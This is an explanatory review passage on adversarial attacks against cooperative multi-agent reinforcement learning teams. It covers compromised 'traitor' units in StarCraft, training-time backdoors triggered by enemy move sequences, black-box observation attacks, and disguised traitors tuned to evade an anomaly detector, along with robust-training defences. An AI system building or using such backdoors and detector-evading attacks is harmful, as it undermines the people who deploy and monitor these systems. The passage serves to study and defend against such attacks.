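A Stalker that acted at random lowered the team's win rate from 99.8% to 3.4%, and one that followed the learned policy lowered it to zero. The difference was larger in reward, which fell by 8.90 points with random play and 10.61 with the learned policy, but random play still accounted for 84% of the loss. On 2s3z, the Stalker could therefore make the team lose almost every game just by not contributing, whereas in the humanoid contest You Shall Not Pass, random opponents almost never won, so the adversary had to find a weakness.

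The team can still win most games if random actions are brief and scattered. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a QMIX team on the same map. They added noise to one randomly picked unit's observation at every step and, 30% of the time, forced one randomly picked unit to take a random action. The team won 75.0% of games, compared with 97.6% undisturbed. Each unit acted at random only about 6% of the time, whereas the Stalker in the earlier experiment did so for the whole game.

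Recordings of the attacked games suggest why the Stalker's behaviour hurt its team so much. When it took the locally worst actions, it walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden, even after its teammates had died. Under the learned policy, it also left its team at once and hid until the battle was almost lost. It then walked towards the enemy, usually backed away once it came within sight, and died. Lin and colleagues sometimes saw it lure teammates away, but it spent most of the game away from the fight.

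### Would the team lose as much without the unit?

Without the Stalker, four units are fighting five. The armies on 2s3z are equal at the start, so the missing unit could be enough to lose the battle even if no teammate made a mistake. The obvious control is to remove the Stalker and let the other four units play with their existing policies. Neither Lin and colleagues nor the researchers who later compromised single units in other ways ran this control, so we don't know how much of the damage came from sabotage and how much from losing a fifth of the army.

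Lee and colleagues ran a similar test for a different purpose, with no attacker involved. They disabled one or two randomly chosen allies on six StarCraft maps, including 2s3z, and most of the teams they tested did much worse. On 1c3s5z, where each side has nine units, the ordinary QMIX team won 80.8% of games with one unit missing and 35.4% with two missing. On MMM, where each side has ten units, it won 51.0% with one missing and 1.0% with two missing.

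Much of the damage on 2s3z therefore likely came from the Stalker's absence alone. But the test doesn't give an exact figure for Lin and colleagues' attack, because a randomly chosen unit on 2s3z is a Zealot three times out of five, and Stalkers and Zealots do different jobs. The teams also came from separate training runs.

Even a control with one unit missing would not separate avoidable from unavoidable loss, because four units trained for a team of five may fight worse than they need to. Separating the two would require training a new team against the saboteur.

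### Ten Marines and a traitor

One comparison suggests that the avoidable part of the harm can be large. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested QMIX and MAPPO teams on 2s3z and on 11m, a map adapted for the study to give each side eleven Marines. The attacker, trained with a version of DQN that has a memory, directly controlled one unit's actions. It saw neither the full game state nor the other units' observations. It was rewarded when allies were hurt or killed and when the team lost, and penalized when the team hurt the enemy or won.

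Each of the four teams played 32 games. Without a traitor, the teams lost one of 128 games in total. With a traitor, MAPPO won no games on either map, while QMIX won none on 2s3z and two on 11m. Guo and colleagues take those two wins as a sign that QMIX withstands traitors better than MAPPO, but a difference of two games in 32 could easily be luck.

The researchers modified the standard map 10m_vs_11m, on which ten Marines face eleven. They note that trained teams of ten almost always win on the original map. When they added an eleventh Marine that worked against its own team, the team almost always lost, despite having an extra unit.

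Units in this benchmark cannot shoot their allies, so a traitor can do harm only by withholding its help, getting in the way or drawing others into bad positions. In the recordings, the traitor mostly hid behind its team during the fight, then walked forward and died once the others were dead. If that was all it did, ten Marines who knew to expect no help from it could have fought as they do on the standard map and would probably have won, so nearly all of the loss would be avoidable.

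That conclusion depends on the traitor being harmless when ignored. Guo and colleagues think the traitor also affected its teammates' decisions, and they did not train a new team against it. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that the loss of one Marine's firepower alone decided the battles on 11m.

They also altered observations using FGSM, with access to the networks' weights, changing each feature by at most 0.05. On 2s3z this cut the win rate to 9.38% for QMIX but only to 65.62% for MAPPO. On 11m the figures were 0% and 31.25%. (According to the paper's text, both algorithms fell below 15%, but these figures contradict that for MAPPO.) MAPPO's advantage disappeared when the attacker controlled a unit's actions. That makes sense, because an attack on observations has to work through the unit's own network, while direct control bypasses it, so the network's resistance to altered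 inputs doesn't protect the team.

### A fault that waits for a signal

The attackers so far attacked after training had ended. An attacker who can interfere with training has other options, some of them crude. When Guo and colleagues flipped the sign of the largest 10% of rewards during training, the resulting teams fled from the enemy and won no games, which anyone testing them would notice at once.

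A backdoor is harder to notice. It is planted during training and stays inactive until the policy meets a particular signal. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) planted one in a single unit of a trained team and left the other units' policies unchanged. The signal was a set sequence of moves, at set distances, that an enemy unit made near the backdoored unit over four or five time steps. Once the sequence was complete, the backdoored unit turned against its team for 20 time steps, or 40 on the 2s3z map. The signal appeared in 5% of the training games, or 2% on 2s3z.

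The attacker must be able to retrain one unit before the team goes into use. The attacker could be a contractor whom the owner pays to train the policies, or a participant who contributes one member to a shared team. The attacker also needs a simulator that contains the teammates' policies and, during the game, control of an enemy unit to give the signal.

During the attack period, the backdoored unit trained on the reward

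$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r_t^{FS} + \lambda\, r_t^{AD}.$$

The first part, $r_t^{FS}$, rises as the teammates' next observations get closer to those from the worst moment in a set of recorded games. The second, $r_t^{AD}$, counts how many teammates change their next action because of what the backdoored unit did. To compute it, Fang and colleagues let the unit act normally for one step, noted what its teammates would do next, rewound the simulator, and reran the step with the hostile action. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5, weighting both parts equally.

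They attacked MAPPO, QMIX and VDN. VDN is similar to QMIX but simpler, because it adds up the units' action values instead of passing them through a mixing network. The table compares their results on 2s3z with those of the attackers who controlled a Stalker directly.

| Attack and team | Win rate before | Win rate under attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, QMIX | 99.8% | 0% | 9.39 |
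| Guo and colleagues, QMIX | 96.9% | 0% | 10.07 |
| Guo and colleagues, MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 11.59 |
| Fang and colleagues, VDN | 95.1% | 4.3% | 9.98 |
| Fang and colleagues, QMIX | 95.9% | 1.9% | 9.86 |
| Fang and colleagues, MAPPO | 97.9% | 16.7% | 11.70 |

Without the signal, the backdoored QMIX team won 92.8% of games and the backdoored MAPPO team won 90.8%. Both win rates were a few percentage points lower than the original teams', but an owner who had never seen the original team play would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

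The rewards under attack are very similar, even though the attackers' methods and access differed greatly. All four results for QMIX and VDN lie between 9.39 and 10.07, and a QMIX team with one Stalker that moved at random scored 11.10. This is weak evidence that most of the damage came from losing one unit's help, whatever else the attacker did, because different attacks can produce the same total reward in different ways.

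Guo and colleagues' QMIX team earned its 10.07 points while killing an average of only 1.34 of the five enemies, so most of the points must have come from wounding enemies without killing them. Fang and colleagues saw something similar after giving their signal, when the other units stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time, attacked less and moved more. The backdoored unit had left the main fight but stayed within its teammates' sight, and some of them followed it.

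One compromised member does more damage in a smaller team. On 3m, where each side has three Marines, the backdoor cut the QMIX team's reward from 19.81 to 2.28. On 8m, with eight Marines a side, the reward fell from 19.73 to 9.67. The win rates fell to 0% and 4.6%, which hardly shows this difference, because a team that loses nearly every game has a win rate near zero however badly it loses.

### Attackers with less access

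Few attackers will have a copy of the network that controls the unit they want to compromise. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers with and without a copy. An attacker without one trains a substitute policy, learns changes that fool it, and relies on the same changes fooling the real policy.

Many earlier attacks on observations worked out each change separately. He and colleagues use a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, to choose each change in the light of the earlier ones. A series of small changes can then steer the policy towards a bad outcome many steps later. The transformer learns from recorded attacks. It favours changes with a high advantage $A$, meaning changes that did more damage than was typical in the same situation. Since estimates of $A$ can be far too high in unfamiliar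 situations, the method replaces it with

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|},$$

which stays close to $A$ when $A$ is small and never exceeds $1/\lambda$.

Most of the tests used single agents. In the Atari game Breakout, for instance, the attack cut a DQN player's average score from 356 to 7 with full access and to 28 with a substitute. Using the substitute weakened the attack only slightly relative to the total damage.

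He and colleagues then repeated the StarCraft set-up, attacking a QMIX team on 2s3z by changing one Stalker's observations. Averaged over ten random seeds, their attack lowered the reward and the win rate more than five general-purpose attacks did. It also lowered the reward more than FGSMLW, an attack designed for cooperative teams, did. They published these results in a chart without exact values, so the table above doesn't include them.

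The comparison with FGSMLW may be less impressive than it sounds. Its name and set-up match Lin and colleagues' combination of FGSM with locally worst actions, which left the team with a reward of 11.63. If the two are the same method, He and colleagues beat one of the weaker attacks from 2020, and it is unclear how their attack compares with the strongest one.

An attacker can manage with even less access. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) assumes an attacker that can read the observations of units already in use and add small changes to them. This attacker sees no actions, rewards or weights, and has no simulator in which to train a substitute.

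Their attack relies on the fact that teammates usually see much the same battle. Units that want to concentrate their fire on the weakest enemy, for example, have to agree on which enemy that is. The attacker first trains a network $f$ to predict each unit's observation $o_i$ from the observations of all the others, written $o_{-i}$. The average error of its predictions is

$$J(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \big(f(o_{-i}) - o_i\big)^2.$$

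A low error means that the units' views fit together. The attacker then searches for changes of at most $\epsilon$ per feature that make the error as large as possible. Each unit's view may still look plausible by itself, but it no longer matches what its teammates see.

A record of 1,000 time steps was enough for the attack, and records of up to 100,000 brought no visible improvement. According to Andam and colleagues, previous methods needed millions. They tested the attack on six StarCraft maps, not including 2s3z, with teams of 5, 10 and 27 units, and it consistently lowered the team's reward on all six. They did not measure the attack by win rate, so their results are hard to compare with the others.

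They also designed an attack for someone who can see nothing and can only add a fixed pattern to each unit's observation. The patterns are orthogonal to one another, so they push the units' observations in unrelated directions. In a game where two agents have to catch the same target, this would be like making the target appear farther north to one agent and farther east to the other. On several StarCraft maps, this blind attack did little better than random noise.

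These attackers know less, so they need access to more of the team. The attack that reads observations stayed strong when it altered those of at least half the team, and was weaker when it altered fewer. This fits how the attack works, since distorting one unit's view leaves its teammates in agreement with one another. Even to compute the changes for one unit, the attacker has to read what the others see, so someone who has broken into only a single Stalker could not use the method as it stands.

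## Can a traitor mislead its teammates, or does it only stop helping?

In most of the recorded StarCraft attacks, the traitor left the fight, hid, and died after its teammates had died. This hurts the team even if no teammate reacts to the traitor, because one fewer unit is fighting. A traitor could also change what its teammates do, for instance by leading them into a bad position. The remedy is for teammates to be able to take over the traitor's work in the first case and to stop following it in the second.

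### Withholding and misleading

Withholding is the loss of the traitor's own contribution, while misleading is the loss caused when teammates choose worse actions in response to what the traitor does. A team can often avoid part of the loss from withholding, so this distinction differs from the one between avoidable and unavoidable loss. In *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022), agents trained with QMIX had to press buttons, and each learned to press the one nearest to it. When one agent broke down, its partner pressed its own button and then wandered about without trying the other. The broken agent did nothing to mislead its partner, but with a better policy the partner would have pressed both buttons.

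It is easiest to see a traitor mislead its teammates when agents exchange messages. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a self-interested agent learned to send false messages about how much of an area the group had covered, while the cooperative agents' messages stayed truthful. When the cooperative agents continued training alongside it, they learned to counteract the false messages, which then no longer hurt their performance. The units in most StarCraft teams send no messages, so a traitor can influence its teammates only through its position and actions.

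Some harm fits neither description. A traitor can physically block a teammate's path, or its movements can give information away to an opponent.

### How to reward a traitor for misleading

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Neural Networks*, 2025) presents an attack that rewards one compromised agent, the traitor, for changing its teammates' actions. "Minority influence" is a term from social psychology for a few people swaying a larger group. The attacker trains the traitor in a simulator alongside frozen teammates and does not need their weights. During training, the attacker can use the full game state and everyone's actions, but during the attack the traitor has only its own observations.

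The attacker trains a network to predict each teammate's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions. Suppose a traitor stands beside a teammate that is fighting two enemies, one wounded and one healthy, and the network makes these predictions:

| Traitor's action | Teammate shoots wounded enemy | Teammate shoots healthy enemy | Teammate moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 80% | 10% | 10% |
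| Fall back | 30% | 20% | 50% |

To turn such predictions into a reward, Li and colleagues began with mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Here it measures how much the traitor's action reveals about the teammate's next action:

$$I(a_\alpha;\, a_i' \mid s, \mathbf{a}_\nu) = H(a_i' \mid s, \mathbf{a}_\nu) - H(a_i' \mid s, a_\alpha, \mathbf{a}_\nu).$$

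The traitor's action is $a_\alpha$, the teammates' current actions are $\mathbf{a}_\nu$, and the next action of teammate $i$ is $a_i'$. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero if one action is certain and highest if all actions are equally likely. The term before the minus sign is the overall uncertainty about the teammate's next action, and the term after it is the uncertainty that remains once the traitor's action is known.

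Li and colleagues dropped the remaining uncertainty from the traitor's reward. Keeping it would encourage the traitor to make its teammates predictable. The easiest way to do that is to choose actions after which the teammates behave predictably anyway, since their policies are frozen and the traitor's is not. Such actions need not disturb the teammates.

Another problem is that mutual information is highest when the traitor tosses a coin between advancing and falling back, although always falling back does more to stop the teammate from shooting the wounded enemy. In the table, both terms equal 0.92 bits if the traitor always advances and 1.49 bits if it always falls back, so the mutual information is zero in both cases. The coin toss gives terms of 1.406 and 1.204 bits, which leaves 0.202. If we drop the second term, the remaining uncertainty, always falling back scores highest, at 1.49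 bits.

Uncertainty is not the same as harm, however, since a teammate may be undecided between two good actions. Li and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting the entropy of a distribution $p$ over $|A|$ actions as

$$H(p) = \log |A| - D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \mathcal{U}),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ gives every action the same probability. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Maximising the uncertainty therefore means pushing the teammate towards choosing evenly among all its actions. Once the goal takes this form, the attacker can replace the even spread with a more harmful target.

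Another learning agent, called the targeted adversarial oracle, proposes the targets. At each step it receives the full state and everyone's actions, and selects one target action $\tau_i$ for each teammate. It learns by trial and error which proposals lead to more damage. The oracle never acts in the game, and it affects the traitor only through a bonus during training. For games with a fixed list of actions, the bonus for teammate $i$ is

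$$I_i = -\lVert \bar{p}_i - \mathbf{1}_{\tau_i} \rVert_1 = -2\,\big(1 - \bar{p}_i(\tau_i)\big).$$

Here $\bar{p}_i$ is the predicted distribution of the teammate's next action, averaged over the actions the traitor might take under its policy, and $\mathbf{1}_{\tau_i}$ is a distribution that puts all its weight on the target. The middle expression adds up the differences between the two distributions, and it simplifies to the form on the right because probabilities sum to one.

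If the target is for the teammate to move away, a traitor gets −1.8 by always advancing, −1.0 by always falling back, and −1.4 by choosing between the two with equal probability. If the target is for the teammate to shoot the healthy enemy, switching from always advancing to always falling back gains only 0.2, because the traitor has little effect on that action. A good target must therefore be a harmful action that the traitor can influence.

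The traitor's full reward is

$$r_{AMI} = r_\alpha + \lambda \sum_i I_i.$$

In StarCraft, the ordinary attack reward $r_\alpha$ rises when the team suffers losses and falls when the enemy suffers them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how important influence is. In the example, at $\lambda = 0.1$, always falling back earns 0.08 more per step than always advancing. At $\lambda = 0$, the method reduces to the ordinary adversarial policy of Gleave and colleagues. The sum includes $r_\alpha$ at every value of $\lambda$, so the traitor can still gain by withholding its help.

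### Ten robots told to gather

Li and colleagues tested the attack on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that start scattered around an indoor arena and have to gather in one place. They trained the policies in simulation, then used them on real robots without further training. The attacker controlled one robot and earned more reward the farther apart the robots were. They ran this attack and each rival method ten times in the arena.

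Under the rival attacks, the traitor drove away and the other nine robots gathered as usual. Only Adversarial Minority Influence drew another robot away to join the traitor. The attack's average reward in the arena was 5.43 points higher than that of the best rival, a statistically significant difference.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a traitor can mislead its teammates, because nine robots can gather without the tenth. A robot that drives away alone leaves nine pairs of robots far apart. If one other robot joins it, sixteen pairs are far apart, which is consistent with the attacker's extra reward. The influence was limited, however, because eight of the nine loyal robots still gathered. The description of who followed the traitor also comes from photographs of final positions, which don't show how reliably the attack drew a robot away over the ten trials.

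### Late arrival and scattered fire

The researchers also attacked MAPPO teams in twelve simulated tasks. Six were StarCraft maps, and six came from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where several agents each control some joints of a single simulated robot that has to run fast. Adversarial Minority Influence did more damage than rival attacks in ten of the twelve. The MuJoCo results are weak evidence of whether the traitor misled its teammates, because a badly moving joint can slow the whole body even if the other joints move exactly as before.

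Teammates' reactions are easier to see in StarCraft. On the map 10m_vs_11m, Li and colleagues saw the team split in two, and some Marines met the whole enemy army while others were still on their way. The early arrivals died, and the enemy then concentrated its fire on the rest. The team scattered its fire across many targets, although a team normally wins by killing enemies one at a time.

The oracle's targets matched this behaviour. At the start, it proposed that two Marines move north, which delayed them, while others went straight east towards the enemy. Once the shooting began, it proposed different enemies for different Marines. Its targets were more definite for the two Marines that the traitor influenced most than for a third that was harder to influence.

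It is harder to tell how much these changes hurt the team. If one of the ten Marines doesn't fight, nine are left against eleven, and the team may lose for that reason alone. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Li and colleagues did not establish whether the victims failed because of the traitor's influence or because they had lost an ally. In their own experiments, they report, a single member acting at random could greatly increase the team's failure rate.

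The comparison with rival attacks partly answers this objection. Every attack removed one loyal member from the team, so the extra damage from Adversarial Minority Influence must have another cause. That extra damage appears to be modest. In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran both this attack and the ordinary adversarial policy on four StarCraft maps with two, three or four traitors. The influence attack earned more reward in eleven of the twelve settings, but only about 4% more on average. This difference may understate how much damage comes from misleading teammates, since an attacker with no influence bonus can still learn to mislead.

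Li and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which mattered, using one StarCraft map and a simulated running robot with six joints. Restoring the remaining uncertainty weakened the attack, as did replacing the oracle's targets with an even spread over all actions. On the running robot, restoring the remaining uncertainty made the attack weaker than the ordinary adversarial policy, which supports their reason for dropping that term. Rewarding plain mutual information was often worse than using no influence bonus, and the gap grew at higher weights.

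The best weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 in StarCraft and 1 for the running robot. Larger values worked less well, perhaps because they make training unstable and magnify errors in the prediction network. The choice of distance measure made little difference, but the StarCraft test was weak because three of the five measures compared are the same function of the target's probability, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

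### When the team has lost nobody

When a team still has all its members, withheld help cannot explain damage to it. Peng and colleagues tested such a case by adding neutral units to StarCraft battles. These units belonged to neither army and could not directly harm the victims' army, but the attacker trained them to increase the damage the victims suffered or to delay their task. The victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8% on 8m, where eight Marines fight eight, and from 96% to zero on MMM, where each side has ten units. The victims had trained with neutral units present, but those units had moved at random.

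The attack worked even when the victim had no teammates. When a single Marine fought another, neutral Marines cut its win rate from 100% to 4%. The damage in the larger battles may therefore have come from weaknesses in how each unit fights rather than in how the units cooperate. The win rates also don't show whether the neutral units misled the victims or only blocked them, since a neutral unit can make the victims lose by standing in their way until time runs out.

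*CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) added one to three traitors to full teams of six or eight Marines. The original teams had learned to beat an equal number of enemies almost every time. The traitors could not attack their teammates, but they could collide with them and push them out of formation. The paper compared four types of traitor: some stood still, some moved at random, some learned to minimise the team's reward, and some received an additional reward for pushing the team into unfamiliar positions.

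The researchers measured unfamiliarity with two neural networks that take the victims' positions as input. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on positions that have already come up. The second network's errors are larger on new positions, so an increase in error indicates that the victims have moved somewhere unusual. The researchers trained the second network beforehand on games with randomly moving traitors, so that the disturbances caused by random movement would earn little reward.

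The traitors with the additional reward generally reduced the team's win rate the most, especially when there were at least two of them. They collided with the victims early in the game, then moved back and forth at the edge of the victims' sight. The traitors that learned only to minimise the team's reward tended to run away, as the traitors in earlier experiments had.

This is good evidence that a traitor can do more than stop helping. But collisions physically move the victims, so some of the damage probably came from obstruction rather than bad decisions. The result also doesn't prove that unfamiliar positions are harmful in themselves. Chen and colleagues chose a form of the additional reward that, according to their proof, leaves the traitors' best policy unchanged. The reward can therefore help the traitors find a harmful policy faster, but it doesn't make unfamiliarity part of their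 final goal.

### Sabotaging oneself or sabotaging others

*Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2022) compared attackers with these different aims. Two of the attacks were self-destructive, meaning they made the compromised agent do its own job badly. One did so at random moments, and the other when the agent's normal policy strongly preferred one action, on the assumption that a mistake would then do more harm.

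The other two attacks were aimed at the rest of the team. One minimised the team's total reward. The other, which they call counterfactual, rewarded the compromised agent for changing its teammates' predicted actions:

$$r_{att} = \sum_t \gamma^t\, D_{KL}\big(p(a_{-m} \mid a_m, s)\,\|\,p(a_{-m} \mid a_m^*, s)\big).$$

Here $a_m$ is the action the compromised agent would normally take, $a_m^*$ is the hostile replacement, and $a_{-m}$ stands for the teammates' actions. The reward is high if the teammates would react very differently to $a_m^*$ than to $a_m$. Unlike the oracle's targets in Adversarial Minority Influence, this formula doesn't depend on whether the reaction is harmful.

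The attacks were tested in three environments. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without communicating. In physical deception, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target, and they try to keep one agent close to it without revealing to an opponent which landmark it is. The third environment was the StarCraft map 3m, where three Marines fight three others. The StarCraft team was trained with QMIX, and the teams in the other two environments were trained with MADDPG, another standard algorithm.

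The table gives the results when the attacker knew the teammates' policies and replaced the compromised agent's action on 25% of the steps.

| Attack | Landmarks covered | Distance from target in physical deception | StarCraft win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 0.163 | 95.5% |
| Self-destructive, random moments | 1.31 | 0.225 | 32% |
| Self-destructive, chosen moments | 1.31 | 0.418 | 18% |
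| Counterfactual | 1.01 | 0.196 | 19% |
| Minimise team reward | 1.10 | 0.188 | 21% |

In cooperative navigation, attacks aimed at the rest of the team did more harm than self-destructive ones. In physical deception, the self-destructive attacks did more harm, and choosing when to attack made a large difference. In StarCraft, three of the four attacks were about equally harmful at this rate, and the randomly timed one was clearly weaker. When the attacker had to estimate its teammates' policies from observation, the counterfactual attack and the self-destructive attack at chosen moments both left a win rate of 13.5% in StarCraft.

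Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that their attacks reduced team reward by 33% to 89.6%. All these figures come from the self-destructive attack at chosen moments, applied at the highest rate. It cut reward by about 33% in cooperative navigation, 85% to 87% in physical deception, and 84% to 89.6% in StarCraft. The figures therefore measure the effect of one agent doing its own job badly, and are not evidence that an attacker deliberately manipulated its teammates.

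However, we can't fully tell from an attacker's aim how it caused the damage. In cooperative navigation, if one of the three agents left and the other two carried on as before, the team would lose about a third of its coverage. When the attacker controlled every action and knew the teammates' policies, coverage fell by 64% to 70% under all four attacks. Even a self-destructive agent therefore seems to have disrupted the others, either by changing their decisions or by getting in their way. Conversely, an attacker that aims to minimise the team's reward may do so most easily by withholding help.

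In some recorded games, the compromised agent misled its teammates. In cooperative navigation, an agent under the counterfactual attack left its landmark just before a teammate reached another landmark. The teammate then stood between two empty landmarks for the rest of the game. In StarCraft, the compromised Marine sometimes led a teammate into attacking the enemy and then ran away. Under the other StarCraft attacks, it usually stayed away from its team and approached the enemy only after its teammates had lost.

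Physical deception shows why dividing a traitor's actions into withholding help and misleading teammates is too simple. When the compromised agent left the decoy landmark, it gave the opponent a clue about the real target. This hurt the team whether or not the loyal agent changed its behaviour.

### Several traitors working together

A traitor with accomplices might be able to mislead a team more effectively. Niu and colleagues tested this by turning two, three or four members of a StarCraft team into traitors that worked together in one of three ways:

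- Collective traitors combine their observations through a transformer network and attack at every step.
- Disguised traitors also share observations, but they attack only when a learned score passes a threshold. Otherwise they follow the loyal policy.
- Spying traitors make that decision individually, so some can behave loyally and pass on what they see while others attack.

Niu and colleagues define disruption as the team's expected reward without an attack minus its expected reward under attack, $D = J_{normal} - J_{adv}$. They define stealth as

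$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{1}{D_{KL}(P_i^M \,\|\, P_i^N) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of traitors, and $P_i^M$ and $P_i^N$ are the distributions of the action sequences that agent $i$ produces under its hostile and normal policies. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A traitor that acts almost exactly like a loyal member has a very high stealth score. In the experiments, they measured stealth by the number of alarms that an anomaly detector raised about the traitors per time step, and damage by the traitors' reward.

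The collective traitors earned the highest reward on all four maps, whatever their number. They beat the strongest attack by traitors acting independently by only 0.1% to 6.4%, and the margin was generally largest on the two maps with the most varied mixture of units. Adding more traitors had a greater effect. On 8m, doubling the collective traitors from two to four raised their reward by 25%, from 13.68 to 17.07. With four traitors in a team of eight, only four loyal Marines face eight enemies, so the loss of fighting strength probably explains much of this increase.

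On a map with mixed units and three traitors, disguise reduced alarms by much more than it reduced reward. The detector raised 2.13 alarms per step against collective traitors, who earned a reward of 18.70. It raised 1.62 against disguised traitors, who earned 18.51, and 1.41 against spying traitors, who earned 18.29. Spying traitors thus set off a third fewer alarms than collective ones and earned about 2% less reward. The loss was larger on 8m, where three spying traitors earned 10% less than three collective ones.

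Timing also mattered, since disguised traitors earned more than traitors that attacked equally often at random moments. A disguised traitor still does its job between attacks, so it withholds less help than one that hides all game. But the main experiments used low thresholds. When Niu and colleagues varied the threshold on one map, lower values led to more frequent attacks, and their main setting for that map was the lowest they tried. The high rewards of disguised traitors therefore don't prove that a few well-timed attacks are enough.

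### Do traitors create situations the team never trained for?

Liu and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, attribute their results to the traitor pushing its teammates into situations unlike those in training. This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues measured rewards and behaviour, and did not check whether the activity inside the teammates' networks was unusual. Gleave and colleagues did find such activity, but only in two-player contests.

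Unfamiliarity can also explain why a team fails when a traitor only stops helping, because a missing teammate is itself unfamiliar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) compares two policies for drones that collect data as a team, one trained with a fixed number of drones and the other with teams of different sizes. In tests where drones failed partway through the task, with no attacker involved, the success rate of the fixed-size policy dropped sharply as failures became more likely, while the other policy's stayed high. So if a StarCraft team fails when a traitor hides, unfamiliarity may well be the reason, and the failure would not show that the traitor misled anyone.

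A traitor trained to do damage may exploit much the same weakness as one that acts at random. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds strong correlations between how well policies withstand random attacks and how well they withstand attacks optimised to do damage. This could be because both kinds of attack hurt teams by creating unfamiliar situations, but there are other possible causes. For example, a policy that wins by a large margin can make more mistakes of any kind and still win.

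Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same frozen team with the traitor, with a member that stands still, with one that acts at random, and with that member removed from the map. Any damage beyond what removal causes must come from something the traitor does. They could then hide the traitor from its teammates, as Gleave and colleagues hid the fallen blocker from the runner. In StarCraft, this would mean giving the teammates the input they receive when the traitor is out of sight. If the team did better with the traitor hidden, its visible behaviour had been misleading them. If hiding it made no difference but removing it helped, it had probably been blocking them or giving the enemy an advantage.

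Testing the role of unfamiliarity requires examining activity inside the teammates' networks. Researchers could record this activity in normal games, fit a statistical model to it, and measure how unusual the activity becomes in each condition. They would also have to check whether the teammates make their serious mistakes when the activity is most unusual, since unusual activity can be harmless.

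The team's reward cannot identify those mistakes. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well, and points out that a low reward does not show which of the two occurred. It proposes comparing the agents' estimates of the reward still to come. Agents that share a reward should make similar estimates, so a large gap suggests that they expect different things to happen. If the gaps between loyal members widened just before a traitor's team began to lose, that would suggest the traitor had disrupted their coordination. The test would need each member to estimate the shared reward, which the separate scores in a QMIX team are not designed to do.

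## Can a team be trained to withstand a traitor, or to notice one?

A team that has trained only with loyal members has had no reason to learn what to do about a disloyal one. The direct remedy is to put a traitor into the training games. The attacker learns to hurt the team while the team learns to play well in spite of it, and the aim is to find the team policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\rho} V(\pi, \rho).$$

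Here $V(\pi,\rho)$ is the team's expected reward when its loyal members follow the policy $\pi$ and the traitor follows $\rho$.

Preparing for the worst can make a team do worse when everyone is honest, as it did for the robot that always carried the small box. How much worse varies a lot between tasks. Kazari and Dán compared an ordinary MAPPO team with teams from three existing methods of robust training. On the StarCraft map 2s3z with no attacker, the ordinary team won 96% of games and the robust teams won 94% to 98%, so robust training made almost no difference. The robust teams did much worse in Level-Based Foraging, where agents cooperate to collect food on a grid. On a scale where 0 is the lowest reward in the comparison and 1 is about the highest, the ordinary team scored 0.97 and the robust teams 0.59, 0.71 and 0.79. Perhaps a StarCraft team is strong enough to win even when it plays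 cautiously, whereas every wasted move reduces a forager's reward.

Some of the apparent drop in performance when robustly trained teams play without an attacker comes from training runs that fail. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained teams five times on the map 1c3s5z with RARL, an older robust method. Without an attacker, these teams won 84% of games on average, compared with 99% for QMIX, but the standard deviation between runs was 34 points. Four good runs and one failed run would produce about those figures.

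### An attacker with partial control

The worst case may also be too pessimistic. A hijacker whose crew resists, for example, controls the vehicle only some of the time. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, model this by letting the agent follow the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ otherwise:

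$$\pi_\alpha = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha.$$

At $\epsilon = 1$ this is an ordinary adversarial policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's loss cannot exceed $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This limit is very loose. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the victim can never earn more than 100 in total, and the limit passes 100 once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.005, so it guarantees nothing against an attacker who controls more than one action in 200.

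Two opponents trained together can also fail to settle on stable strategies. In matching pennies, for example, players who keep adjusting to each other's latest habit can cycle through the same strategies. Liu and colleagues let the attacker learn much faster than the victim, so that the victim always trains against something close to its current worst case. They prove that the victim's worst-case result then approaches the best achievable on average. The proof covers policies stored as a table with an entry for every state and action, not neural networks. In a small poker game and a simulated sumo contest, victims trained this way were harder to exploit than victims trained by self-play or against an attacker that learned at the same speed.

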